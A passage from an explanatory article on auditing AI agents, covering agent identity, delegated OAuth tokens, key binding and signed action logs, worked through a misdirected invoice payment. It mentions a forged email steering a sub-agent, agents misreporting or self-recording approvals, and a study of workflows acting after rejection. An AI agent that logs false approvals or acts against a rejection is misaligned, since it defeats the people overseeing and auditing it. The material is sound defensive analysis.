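# Auditing what AI agents do: authenticated identity, signed logs and independent approval

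## What must be known to audit an AI agent's action

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through other programs. A company might let an agent book travel, change a customer database or pay suppliers. Auditing an agent means finding out afterwards what it did, on whose behalf and with whose permission, using evidence that holds up when someone disputes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards.

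Conventional business software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent works in a loop. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent sends the model whatever context it has, the model's output selects a tool, the agent calls the tool, and the result goes back to the model. The loop repeats until the model or the agent's own code ends the task. Because nobody writes the sequence down beforehand, anyone who wants to know it later depends on records. How to make those records dependable is still partly an open question. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, asked industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and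 Authorization* how agents could log their actions verifiably and how to tie those actions to a human's authorization.

### An invoice for €18,400

Maya, an employee, asks her company's purchasing agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €18,400. The agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the job, to look up the supplier's bank details. The purchasing agent then makes a tool call, a request from an agent to another program, asking a payment service to send the money to the account the sub-agent found. Maya is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Her employer could also be considered the principal, and the difference may matter when someone has to bear a loss. The payment service accepts the request because the agent presents a credential, data such as a key or token that proves its identity or authority. Company rules require separate approval for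 any payment above €10,000.

A week later the supplier asks where the money is. It went to an account that nobody at the company recognises.

Several explanations fit. The sub-agent may have taken the account number from a forged email, or the agent may have garbled a correct one. An intruder may have stolen the credential and sent a separate request. A colleague may have used the same login by hand. Or the invoice may have been fake from the start, and everyone handled it correctly. Each explanation puts the loss on a different party and calls for a different fix. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, describes a similar problem for a consumer. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable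 business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three is at fault and so does not know whom to ask for a refund.

An investigator at Maya's company would want answers to six questions.

| Question | What it means for the invoice | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | The purchasing agent, the sub-agent, an intruder or a person with the same login | The payment service's record of the caller's credential |
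| For whom? | Maya, or someone else who uses the agent | Records of each handover from person to agent to sub-agent |
| With what authority? | Which suppliers the agent may pay, and up to what sum | The system that issues permissions |
| Who approved exactly this payment? | Someone other than Maya or the agent, who saw the amount and the account number | An approval system that the agent cannot write to |
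| What happened? | The sum, the receiving account, the time and the result | The payment service and the bank |
| Can anyone trust these records? | Whether someone could have changed or dropped an entry | Copies and signatures outside the operator's control |

*The accountability gap in autonomous AI* (Slocum, 2026) lists similar questions that auditors, regulators and customers may ask a company, and adds whether the agent lost its privileges after the transaction. (Slocum writes for IBM, which sells identity software.) Ordinary logs are poor evidence for answering these questions. Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that they typically record only the execution ("payment executed"), with no clear link to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the authority was passed on. A record of the execution covers part of the fifth row.

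### Which system acted, and what it was allowed to do

Authentication establishes who is calling. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms defines it as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of something bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization is the decision to grant access. Even after the payment service has authenticated the purchasing agent, there can still be good reason to refuse its request for €18,400.

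A genuine credential can also be used for an action that nobody authorized. Software services often pass an access token, a credential that carries permission, from one component to the next. According to the July revision of Kasselman's draft (IETF, 2026), an attacker who finds such a token in a log file or crash dump can use it to start a new transaction and raise the amount. The token and the permission behind it are genuine, but nobody authorized that payment. The draft's remedy is a short-lived token that works for only one transaction with fixed details.

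Suppose the purchasing agent logs in to the payment service through a shared service account called "finance-ops", which an older invoicing script and two accountants also use. The payment service's log shows that finance-ops sent €18,400 at 14:02. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't show which of the four sent the payment, because the caller proved only that it had the shared password. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case with the same gap, in which a mail gateway shows an email from an agent's account that is missing from the agent's own log. The agent may have sent it outside the logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the verdict undecided until another record identifies the sender.

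The arrangement seems to be common. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, found that 43% of their organizations relied on shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under human users' identities, and 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

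Letting the agent use Maya's own login would be worse for her, because every record would then carry her name, including the record of a payment she never saw. Slocum writes that reusing a user's token erases the separation between person and agent and shifts liability onto people who never approved the action. A fixed API key, a long-lived string that a program sends with each request, does not solve this either. Kasselman and colleagues point out that such keys do not identify who is using them, because anyone who holds the string can use it.

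Even with a proper identity for the purchasing agent, the investigator can answer only the first question. Answering the second requires the delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants from Maya to the agent and then to the sub-agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each action record identify both the acting party and the party it acts for, and include an identifier that links the records of one task across all the systems involved.

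### Whether anyone has changed the record

Suppose the agent's log shows the supplier's correct account number, but the bank's statement shows a different one. The agent may have sent the correct number, and something altered it on the way to the bank. Or the agent may have sent the wrong number, and someone changed the log entry after the supplier complained. If the log is an ordinary database table that engineers can edit, an auditor can't tell from the entry which happened, because it shows only what the table contains now.

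A cryptographic hash helps here. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint of the data. NIST requires two properties of an approved function. It must be computationally infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, and infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. If the company computes the hash of the payment record at 14:02 and gives it to its outside accountant, the accountant can hash the record again a month later and compare. One altered digit in the account number gives a different result. The handover is essential. An engineer who can edit both the record and a hash stored beside it will simply compute a new hash. (Hash chains extend the same idea from one entry to a whole log.)

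A hash shows that data has changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a particular piece of data, and anyone can use a mathematically related public key to check the signature, but not to make new ones. This is stronger proof than a code made with a shared key. If the company and the payment service hold the same key, either could have produced the code, so NIST does not credit shared-key codes with non-repudiation, which is protection against someone falsely denying a transaction. If the payment service instead signs a statement that it received an order to pay €18,400 to a particular account, the company cannot alter the statement unnoticed and the service cannot easily disown it.

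A valid signature only ties a statement to a key. If the agent took the account number from a forged email, it will sign an accurate record of a payment to a fraudster. If the company holds the agent's private key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again. If an intruder has copied the key, the signature no longer identifies the signer.

### Who approved exactly this payment

The agent's log also marks the invoice "approved", which appears to satisfy the company's rule for payments above €10,000. But the agent wrote that entry, and it doesn't show whether a manager approved the payment or the agent took Maya's original request as permission. Accounting practice commonly requires one person to approve a payment and another to make it, with an independent record of the approval. Zhao notes that agents often record their own approvals.

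In Zhao's case, the log shows a confirmation in the agent's chat interface under a user's account, but the authorization server, the system that issues permissions, holds no grant that covers the action. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy, provided the server's log is complete. The IETF draft likewise forbids any agent to treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization.

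A manager who approves "supplier invoice, €18,400" has not approved "exactly this payment", because the approval doesn't include an account number. If the sub-agent fetched the number afterwards, the manager never saw the one detail that was wrong. Zhao's example policy therefore ties each approval to the values that determine the action's effect. For an email these are the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and for Maya's invoice they would be the sum, the payee and the account. The draft's minimum list for an audit event includes the agent's identifier, the party it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the decision and the time. Zhao points out that the list omits the values that determine the effect. A log could therefore include everything on the list without showing an investigator the sum, payee or account.

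A person's genuine decision may still not control what happens. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed public workflows from n8n, a platform for chaining online services together, and compared what happened when the reviewer chose Approve or Reject. Reject stopped the action in 55 of the 59 comparable workflows. The other four carried it out anyway, including one that entered its rejection branch but wrote the status "Approved" there. The researchers also tested a bank transfer that was valid only while a reserve remained in the account. When another payment used up the reserve after the approval, the transfer still went through in all four runs with each of three models. An investigator who found a genuine approval in the log would still have to check its conditions and timing against the bank's records.

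*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the word "verified" never appear in a record without a statement of who did the checking, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the actor, and when the checking stopped.

### Logging and auditing

Logging is recording events as they occur. NIST's *audit* entry defines auditing as an "independent review and examination of records and activities" to assess controls and compliance. The purchasing agent can log its work without anyone auditing it.

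In Zhao's scheme, an auditor first specifies the claim to be tested, for instance that every payment above €10,000 in March had prior approval from a second person for that sum and that account. The auditor also specifies which records would settle the claim, who writes them, and what would count as failure. The auditor may then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. One well-documented exception is enough to contradict it, and Maya's invoice could be that exception. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every such payment in March and that each one had the required approval.

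This is why it matters who writes each record. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent that records itself can produce useful operating data but cannot by itself give an outsider proof that nobody can deny. They propose that the user's side record requests and approvals, the agent record its actions and delegations, and the payment service record the request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it. If the account number in the agent's record then differs from the one in the payment service's record, the investigator at least knows where to look.

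### Who might falsify or lose a record

An outside attacker who diverted the €18,400 would want the log to show a normal payment by the purchasing agent, or no payment at all. The agent may misreport its own work, for example by omitting a failed lookup or entering an approval that never took place. It needs no motive to do this, since a model can generate a false log entry as easily as any other false sentence. The operator (the company or vendor that runs the agent) may have a motive to falsify the log, since it could owe the supplier a second €18,400, and it often controls the log and the signing keys. A careless engineer can do as much damage without any motive. In Zhao's case, the permission records for one hour are lost in a storage migration, and Zhao treats the gap as a record-keeping failure rather than as proof that nobody gave permission.

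A safeguard against one of these parties may not protect against another. A password on the log keeps out strangers but not the operator's own administrator, and a signature is useless once the signed entry has been deleted. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is untrustworthy and only partly trust the store of records, so they want a separate account of events from the payment service. They concede that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across every role.

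Specialists disagree about which of these gaps to close first. Some would extend companies' existing identity systems to agents, and others would rely on signed logs that outsiders can check. Others think that no agent should approve its own actions, or that companies should limit what agents can do before relying on logs. They also disagree about whether an unaltered log is complete and true, whether another AI system or a human reviewer counts as an independent check, what evidence regulators and auditors accept, and how much the records should reveal about people such as Maya.

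## The case for extending existing identity systems to agents

Most large companies already run identity and access management systems, which give every employee and program an account, check its credentials and control what it may open. Many specialists in these systems see agents as a new kind of user with familiar problems. They want each agent to have its own identity, separate from Maya's, and limited authority that somebody has delegated to it. They think existing standards can meet most of these requirements.

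In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies are reviving habits that security staff have spent decades trying to end. People share their own passwords with agents, leave long-lived keys in configuration files and grant more access than the task needs. Fisher and Galluzzo would treat agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates them.

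The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, known as AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), came out of the same conviction. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people who started the draft, describes their frustration with proposals that reinvented token formats and other things that already worked. They concluded that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The draft lists six authors, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They know the existing standards well, and several of their employers sell products that use those standards.

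The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, issued a call to action in a white paper of 7 October 2025. According to Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), an unsigned post on a security blog, the paper recommended that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The Foundation concedes that the infrastructure is still maturing and that people expect more of it than anyone has yet implemented. Companies that answered a separate NIST request in March 2026 took a similar position. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that favoured distinct agent identities, and notes a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

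### What NIST proposed, and where its project stands

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The project would cover agents inside a company, such as those that help with office work, respond to security alerts or release software. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially.

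Much of the paper consists of questions, some of them basic. On identification, Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software. On authentication, they ask what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. On delegation, they ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to grant it only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. On logging, they want to link each action to the non-human identity behind it and track where the agent's prompts and input data came from. In Maya's case, a record of those sources might lead to the forged email.

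The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, which still describes the demonstration as "planned". NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series, followed in October. NIST has a direction and a good deal of feedback, but has not yet published a working example that a company could copy. The US government has no unified system of its own either, as intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

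### Giving the purchasing agent its own identity

Engineers call a running program a workload, and companies needed to identify workloads long before they had agents. One framework for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which a program called SPIRE implements. Administrators first register the properties the purchasing agent should have when it runs, such as the packaged copy of the software it starts from and the system account it uses. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE component on the same machine. That component gets details of the running process from the operating system and compares them with the registration. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate for a name such as `spiffe://company.example/agents/purchasing`. The certificate is issued and renewed automatically, so nobody has to copy a password into a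 configuration file.

The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is working on the same problem for programs that operate across several systems. AIMS classes agents as workloads, so WIMSE's mechanisms apply to them directly. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's summary of the March version, adds that each agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name. The title overstates the text's status, because in March it was a proposal by individuals.

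*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rates SPIFFE and WIMSE as the most mature part of the field, but points out that certificates issued under them authenticate the container and not its content. If someone slips a new instruction into the purchasing agent's input, the agent's certificate stays the same.

### Exchanging Maya's token for a delegated one

The agent now has a name, but the payment service also needs to know that it acts for Maya. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" screens, has a procedure for this, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out. (Engineers usually call it RFC 8693.)

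When Maya signs in to the purchasing application, the application receives a token for her. The agent sends that token to the company's authorization server as the "subject token", and its own workload credential as the "actor token". It also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there. The server checks both credentials and looks up whether company policy lets this agent act for Maya. If so, it signs a new token, whose contents might look like this:

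```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/purchasing" },
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1772633220,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash-of-the-agents-public-key" }
}
```

- `sub`, the subject, is the person whose authority the agent uses.
- `act`, the actor, is the party using it.
- `aud`, the audience, is the only service that should accept the token. A supplier's website that received a copy could not spend it at the payment service's competitor.
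- `scope` is what the token permits, here creating payments.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. This one is 14:07 UTC on 4 March 2026, five minutes after the payment.

The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token, and `cnf` ties the token to a key. The payment service checks the server's signature before relying on any field, so the agent cannot replace Maya's name with the finance director's without being detected.

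The audience field has already fixed one common security flaw. Darinor reports that since June 2025 the Model Context Protocol, a popular way to connect agents to tools, has required tool servers to reject tokens meant for other services. Before that, a tool server could forward a user's token to a third company, which might accept it and log the call as the user's own.

But nothing in this token limits the payment to €18,400 or to a particular account. Fisher and Galluzzo point to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which replaces labels such as "payments:create" with structured details. The company could then put the sum, the supplier and the account number into the token, and the payment service could refuse any other payment. This is a considerable improvement, provided the details are right.

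### What the payment service's log shows under impersonation

If the agent had sent Maya's own token, the payment service would have found "maya" in `sub` and no `act` field, as it would if she had made the payment herself.

Token Exchange also allows this, because Jones and colleagues cover impersonation as well as delegation. They describe an impersonator as indistinguishable from the person within the area where the token applies. A company can therefore adopt the standard and still produce records that attribute every action to Maya. For an audit, the authorization server needs to include the actor in the token, and the payment service needs to record it.

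When the company becomes suspicious, a delegated token also lets it disable the purchasing agent while Maya carries on working. If the agent is using Maya's own token, the company has to cut off Maya to stop it. The agent can also do whatever that token allows her to do, including things that have nothing to do with invoices.

Agents that run on an employee's own computer can easily impersonate the employee, because they often inherit the employee's account. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that many developers prefer to work this way and expect it to continue. They suggest running such agents inside a restricted container on the machine. Consumers' agents are harder to manage, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords, is only in the early stages of designing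 credentials for such agents.

### Binding the token to a key

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash. An intruder who stole the purchasing agent's token could use it until 14:07, and the payment service would record the intruder's actions as the agent acting for Maya.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) closes this gap with a public and private key pair. The agent creates the pair and sends the public key to the authorization server when it asks for the token. The server puts a hash of that key in the token's `cnf` field. Each time the agent calls the payment service, it uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The payment service checks the signature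 against the key identified in the token. The intruder has the token but not the private key, so the request fails.

This makes the record much more informative, since a payment under this token now requires a key that only the agent should hold. However, the signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the sum and the account number. If a compromised program between the agent and the payment service changes the account number, the DPoP check will still succeed. A rival proposal, which the IETF's OAuth group discussed in September 2026, would instead use standard signatures for web messages, which can also cover the body. This would help an auditor determine whether the agent requested this account number.

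### Passing narrower authority to the sub-agent

Maya's grant lets the purchasing agent read the supplier directory and create payments. The sub-agent only has to look up an account number, so it should only be able to read the directory. To get its own token, it presents its workload credential and a token that already names Maya and the purchasing agent. The new token has the supplier directory as its audience and "suppliers:read" as its scope, and it expires after perhaps two minutes.

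Each handover may remove permissions but never add any, so the purchasing agent may do for Maya only what she may do herself, and the sub-agent only what the purchasing agent may do. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), another IETF draft, adds that an action should go through only if the agent's authority covers it and Maya herself is entitled to it. Without the agent's own limit, an intruder who takes over the agent gains all of Maya's access. If the system didn't also check Maya's entitlement, someone could trick an agent with wide permissions into fetching records that she has no right to see, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem.

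Narrowing the sub-agent's token gives only limited protection in the invoice case. If the forged email had told the sub-agent to send money, the payment service would have rejected the request because the sub-agent's token doesn't work there. But the sub-agent only had to return a wrong account number to the purchasing agent, which was allowed to pay and sent the money to that account.

Reece also points out that the receiving service often cannot verify that the scope was narrowed. The supplier directory receives only the last token in the chain. It can check that the authorization server signed that token, but not that the server compared the token's scope with the previous token's. Fisher and Galluzzo mention Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to pass the limits of the original authorization along a whole chain of calls.

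### What the nested names prove

The sub-agent's token records the chain by placing one `act` field inside another:

```json
"sub": "maya",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/supplier-lookup",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/purchasing" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it for information only. When a service decides whether to grant access, the standard allows it to use only the current actor and the token's main fields.

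An investigator who finds this token can conclude that the authorization server, or someone with its signing key, attested to this chain, which helps show where to look next. The token doesn't show that Maya asked for this lookup, since the server may have relied on a general permission from months earlier. It also doesn't show what the purchasing agent told the sub-agent to do. The purchasing agent signed nothing in the token, so if its operator denies the handover, the investigator has only the server's record as evidence that it happened.

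The server can also be tricked. Darinor describes an attack called delegation chain splicing, disclosed on the OAuth group's mailing list in February 2026. Suppose an intruder controls a payroll agent that has no part in the invoice task, obtains Maya's token from that task, and presents it with the payroll agent's own credential. Both are genuine, so a server that checks them separately will issue a validly signed token stating that the payroll agent acts for Maya, although she never delegated anything to it.

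As a defence, Token Exchange includes an optional field, `may_act`, that identifies who may act for a token's subject. If Maya's token names only the purchasing agent in that field, the server can reject the payroll agent. Darinor also describes an early WIMSE draft that requires a signed receipt for every handover, linked to the user's original consent. An investigator could then check each step without relying on the server alone.

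### Model, software, running copy and task

"Which agent did this?" can mean several things, and different people at Maya's company would need different answers.

| What the identity refers to | In the invoice case | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model that chose the tool calls | Someone checking whether other agents with the same model make the same mistake |
| Software product | The purchasing agent in a particular version, with its instructions and tools | The developer who has to fix it |
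| Running instance | The copy that started on one server at 13:58 | The engineer who has to stop it and find its logs |
| Task | Maya's request to pay this invoice | The investigator who has to collect everything that belongs to it |

Otsuka and colleagues draw similar distinctions and warn that confusing the levels leads to unsuitable solutions. Two agents can run the same model but behave quite differently because their instructions differ, and one agent configuration can run as thousands of copies at once.

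OAuth does not always distinguish one copy of an application from another. An application traditionally registers once with an authorization server and receives a client identifier, `client_id`, which every installed copy may share. That was good enough when every copy did what its programmer had written, but one copy of an agent may act differently from the others because it has read a forged email. Flanagan, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this problem in a joint session at the IETF's November meeting, and that the standards community has not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it.

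Specifications differ even on which field should contain the agent. By Darinor's account, the March version of AIMS put the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`, whereas Token Exchange puts the actor in `act`. An auditor comparing logs from two systems could look for the agent in the same field of both and find it in only one. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that different types of token represent the actor inconsistently and proposes a common format. In this format, `client_id` identifies the registered application, `sub` identifies the person who grants authority, and the name inside `act` identifies whoever exercises that authority.

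Under existing standards, the company can fill this gap by issuing a workload identity to each running copy. Several copies of a service often share one SPIFFE name, though, so the company would have to decide to separate them. Flanagan argues that a service may not need every level of identity. A payment service mainly has to check that the request comes with valid authority, and extra identifiers make it easier to track the people behind agents. Maya's employer does need to find the right copy, but it can keep that detail in its own records.

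### Who holds the keys, and how to withdraw them

All of these proofs depend on the private keys staying secret. Giving a key to the language model is risky because anything in the model's input may appear in its output. It is safer for the ordinary code around the model to hold the key and sign requests, because a malicious document then can't make the model reveal the key. Such a document could still cause the model to ask for a signed request.

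The authorization server's signing key is the most valuable key, because whoever holds it can create tokens that name Maya and any agent, for any service that trusts that server. The holder may be the company or its identity provider, so these tokens alone are not enough to settle a dispute between the company and the payment service.

Revoking an agent's access may also not take effect immediately. Suppose Maya's company disables the purchasing agent at 14:03. The authorization server will issue no further tokens, but the existing one is valid until 14:07. If the payment service checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept payments for another four minutes. It could check every request with the authorization server, but then it couldn't take payments when that server is down, and each check would reveal the token's use to the company's server. Reece describes the same trade-off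 across organisations, and proposes that services store recent lists of revoked credentials and refuse a request when their list is too old. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, but software can still do a lot in four minutes.

Tokens that the agents obtained with Maya's token may also stay valid after hers is cancelled, because Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event. A company that wants those tokens cancelled too has to build that feature. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

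All of this depends on the delegated token being the agent's only means of access. If the purchasing agent can also find Maya's password in a file or use her open browser session, it can bypass these controls. Reece acknowledges that the proposed requirements do not cover this case, because a valid delegated token shows what the agent presented but not that it had no other access. A company that introduces delegated tokens therefore also has to remove the old credentials, which may well be more tedious than introducing the tokens.

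### An agent that a forged email has misled

Even if the company had given the purchasing agent its own certificate, a delegated token and a protected key, and had limited the sub-agent to reading, the forged email would still have supplied the wrong account number. Every check would have passed, and the agent would still have paid €18,400 to a fraudster. One reader commenting on NIST's post objected that permissions determine what an agent can reach, but not how it uses that access.

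*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why identity records miss this. It distinguishes the history of authority (who passed which permission to whom) from the history of information (which emails, documents and tool results influenced the decision). The forged email appears only in the history of information. It had no authority of its own but used Maya's, so the review counts such attacks as a way around authorization. The review proposes checking both histories at each tool call, so that text from an unknown sender could not determine where money goes.

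Whether more detailed tokens would have helped depends on where the company got the permitted account number. If the company had taken it from its own verified list of suppliers, the payment service would have rejected the fraudster's account. Under the same standard, the authorization server would have signed the fraudster's number if the agent had supplied it when requesting the token.

I expect defenders of identity systems would accept most of this, and Reece places the misuse of legitimate authority outside the draft's scope. Maya might have believed the forged email too, and nobody would have blamed her login. The identity system limits the loss and provides a record that rules out some explanations. The record helps only after the money has gone, but with key binding in place, an investigator can largely set aside the possibility of a stolen token or a colleague using a shared password,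 and turn to the email.

### Trust between organisations

The payment service belongs to another company, so it needs a reason to trust tokens from Maya's employer. Establishing that trust is fairly easy if the employer is an established customer, because the two companies have a contract and can exchange public keys when they sign it.

Verifying identity is harder when the purchasing agent meets an agent from a supplier that the company has never dealt with. Reece splits this into two problems. The first is obtaining the other side's public key, a technical matter that a shared directory could solve. The second is knowing that the key belongs to the real supplier, which isn't a technical matter because at some point someone has to connect the key with an actual business. In a filing to NIST, GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed basing agents' names on them. That would show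 which domain an agent belongs to, but a fraudster could register a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter, and the fraudster's agent would have a valid identity.

Reece thinks the burden is manageable, because two organisations only establish the connection once and can carry it forward when keys change. They can also check more thoroughly when more money is at stake. This seems reasonable for regular suppliers, but it helps less with one-off dealings between strangers, which NIST's project postpones.

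### Whether agents need new protocols

Otsuka and colleagues reject adapting identity systems built for humans. Agents lack the stable bodies and legal standing that people have. Anyone with the model's weights can run more copies, a change of instructions can alter an agent's behaviour, and the same input can produce different outputs. They conclude that agents need an identity infrastructure designed from first principles.

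I find their evidence more persuasive than their conclusion. Because agents are unpredictable, no credential, existing or new, can guarantee their behaviour. Much of the existing machinery also wasn't built for humans. SPIFFE, for example, identifies programs, which people routinely copy, restart and delete, as they do agents. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE as ready for production. They rate OAuth as partly suitable, mainly because it handles a single handover well but long chains badly.

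A narrower argument for new work is more convincing. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a service independently check a chain of narrowing permissions that began in another organisation, while also supporting revocation and a combined audit. Hushmesh, a company that sells an alternative, rightly adds in a comment on NIST's post that anyone who relies on an agent also depends on its operator's administrators, key management and infrastructure, and that these dependencies accumulate as agents from different companies work together.

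Much of the disputed machinery is still on paper:

| Component | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Delegated tokens that name an actor | IETF Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Tokens tied to a key | IETF Proposed Standard since September 2023 |
| Web message signatures for OAuth tokens | A signature that can also cover the request's contents | Proposal, discussed by the OAuth group in September 2026 |
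| AIMS | Guidance on combining the existing standards | Adopted by the WIMSE group, whose own draft had replaced the authors' version by September 2026 |
| OAuth Actor Profile | One consistent format for actors | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| Reece's requirements | A list of what delegation across organisations needs | Individual draft of August 2026, which expires in March 2027 |

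Adoption is a significant step for AIMS, proposed by Kasselman and colleagues, because it means a working group has agreed to develop the text. AIMS isn't yet a standard, and the IETF may still change it a great deal.

The case for existing standards seems strong to me when an agent works inside one company and calls a few known services. Maya's employer could give the purchasing agent its own identity, delegated tokens and protected keys without waiting for any of these drafts, and its investigator's job would be much easier. Something new seems necessary for long chains of agents across companies with no existing relationship. Given the proposals for signed handovers and a common actor format, it may be an extension of OAuth rather than a replacement.

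## The case for signed logs that outsiders can check

With a delegated token, the payment service can tell at 14:02 that the purchasing agent is acting for Maya. By the time the supplier asks for its money a week later, the token has expired, and the investigator has to rely on stored records, most of which the company keeps. If the company uses its log to blame the payment service for the wrong account number, the payment service has little reason to trust the log, because the company could have edited it first.

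Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary logs and vendors' audit consoles cannot settle such disputes, because the operator whose conduct is in question writes them and can change them. Sahu calls a record that the operator can silently edit "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact". Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, similarly objects to central logging services because everyone has to trust whoever runs them. Both want records that someone who distrusts the operator can check without the operator's help.

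### When a protected central log is enough

Most companies would start with something simpler. The agent's machine sends each record straight to a separate store that the engineers who run the agent can't access. The store is write-once, which means data can be added but not changed or deleted. An engineer therefore can't hide a mistake by editing the records.

Cryptographers acknowledge the strengths of this arrangement. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey write that their own scheme is only worth using where the logging machine lacks a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted machine, because with one it could simply send every entry there. They add that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one, which takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026)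 describe a far more elaborate system in *Agent Flight Recorder*, but they too consider write-once storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for internal audits.

A central log is enough when everyone who will rely on it trusts the team that keeps it, and when records reach it before anyone on the agent's machine can alter them. If Maya's employer only wants to find out whether its own agent garbled the account number, a central log is probably enough.

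Even a perfect write-once disk wouldn't convince the payment service, because it can't tell whether the company filled the disk in March or last night. It needs a record that left the company's control in March. Write-once storage also has to work as intended. Crosby and Wallach, who aimed to replace trust in the log's keeper with proofs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), note in their slides that the security of write-only appliances depends on their correct operation. Some products enforce the write-once rule through software on ordinary disks, and an administrator with full access may be able to bypass it.

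### Signing a single record

Sahu's draft defines an action receipt, a signed record of one action that anyone can check away from the system that made it. The payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "step_id": "invoice-task-3",
  "action_id": "payments.create",
  "params": {
    "amount_cents": 1840000,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "account_hash": "hash-of-the-receiving-account"
  },
  "success": true,
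  "ts_ms": 1772632920000,
  "actor": { "agent": "purchasing", "user": "maya" },
  "prev_hash": "hash-of-the-previous-line",
  "public_key": "public-key-of-the-signer",
  "signature": "signature-over-the-fields-above"
}
```

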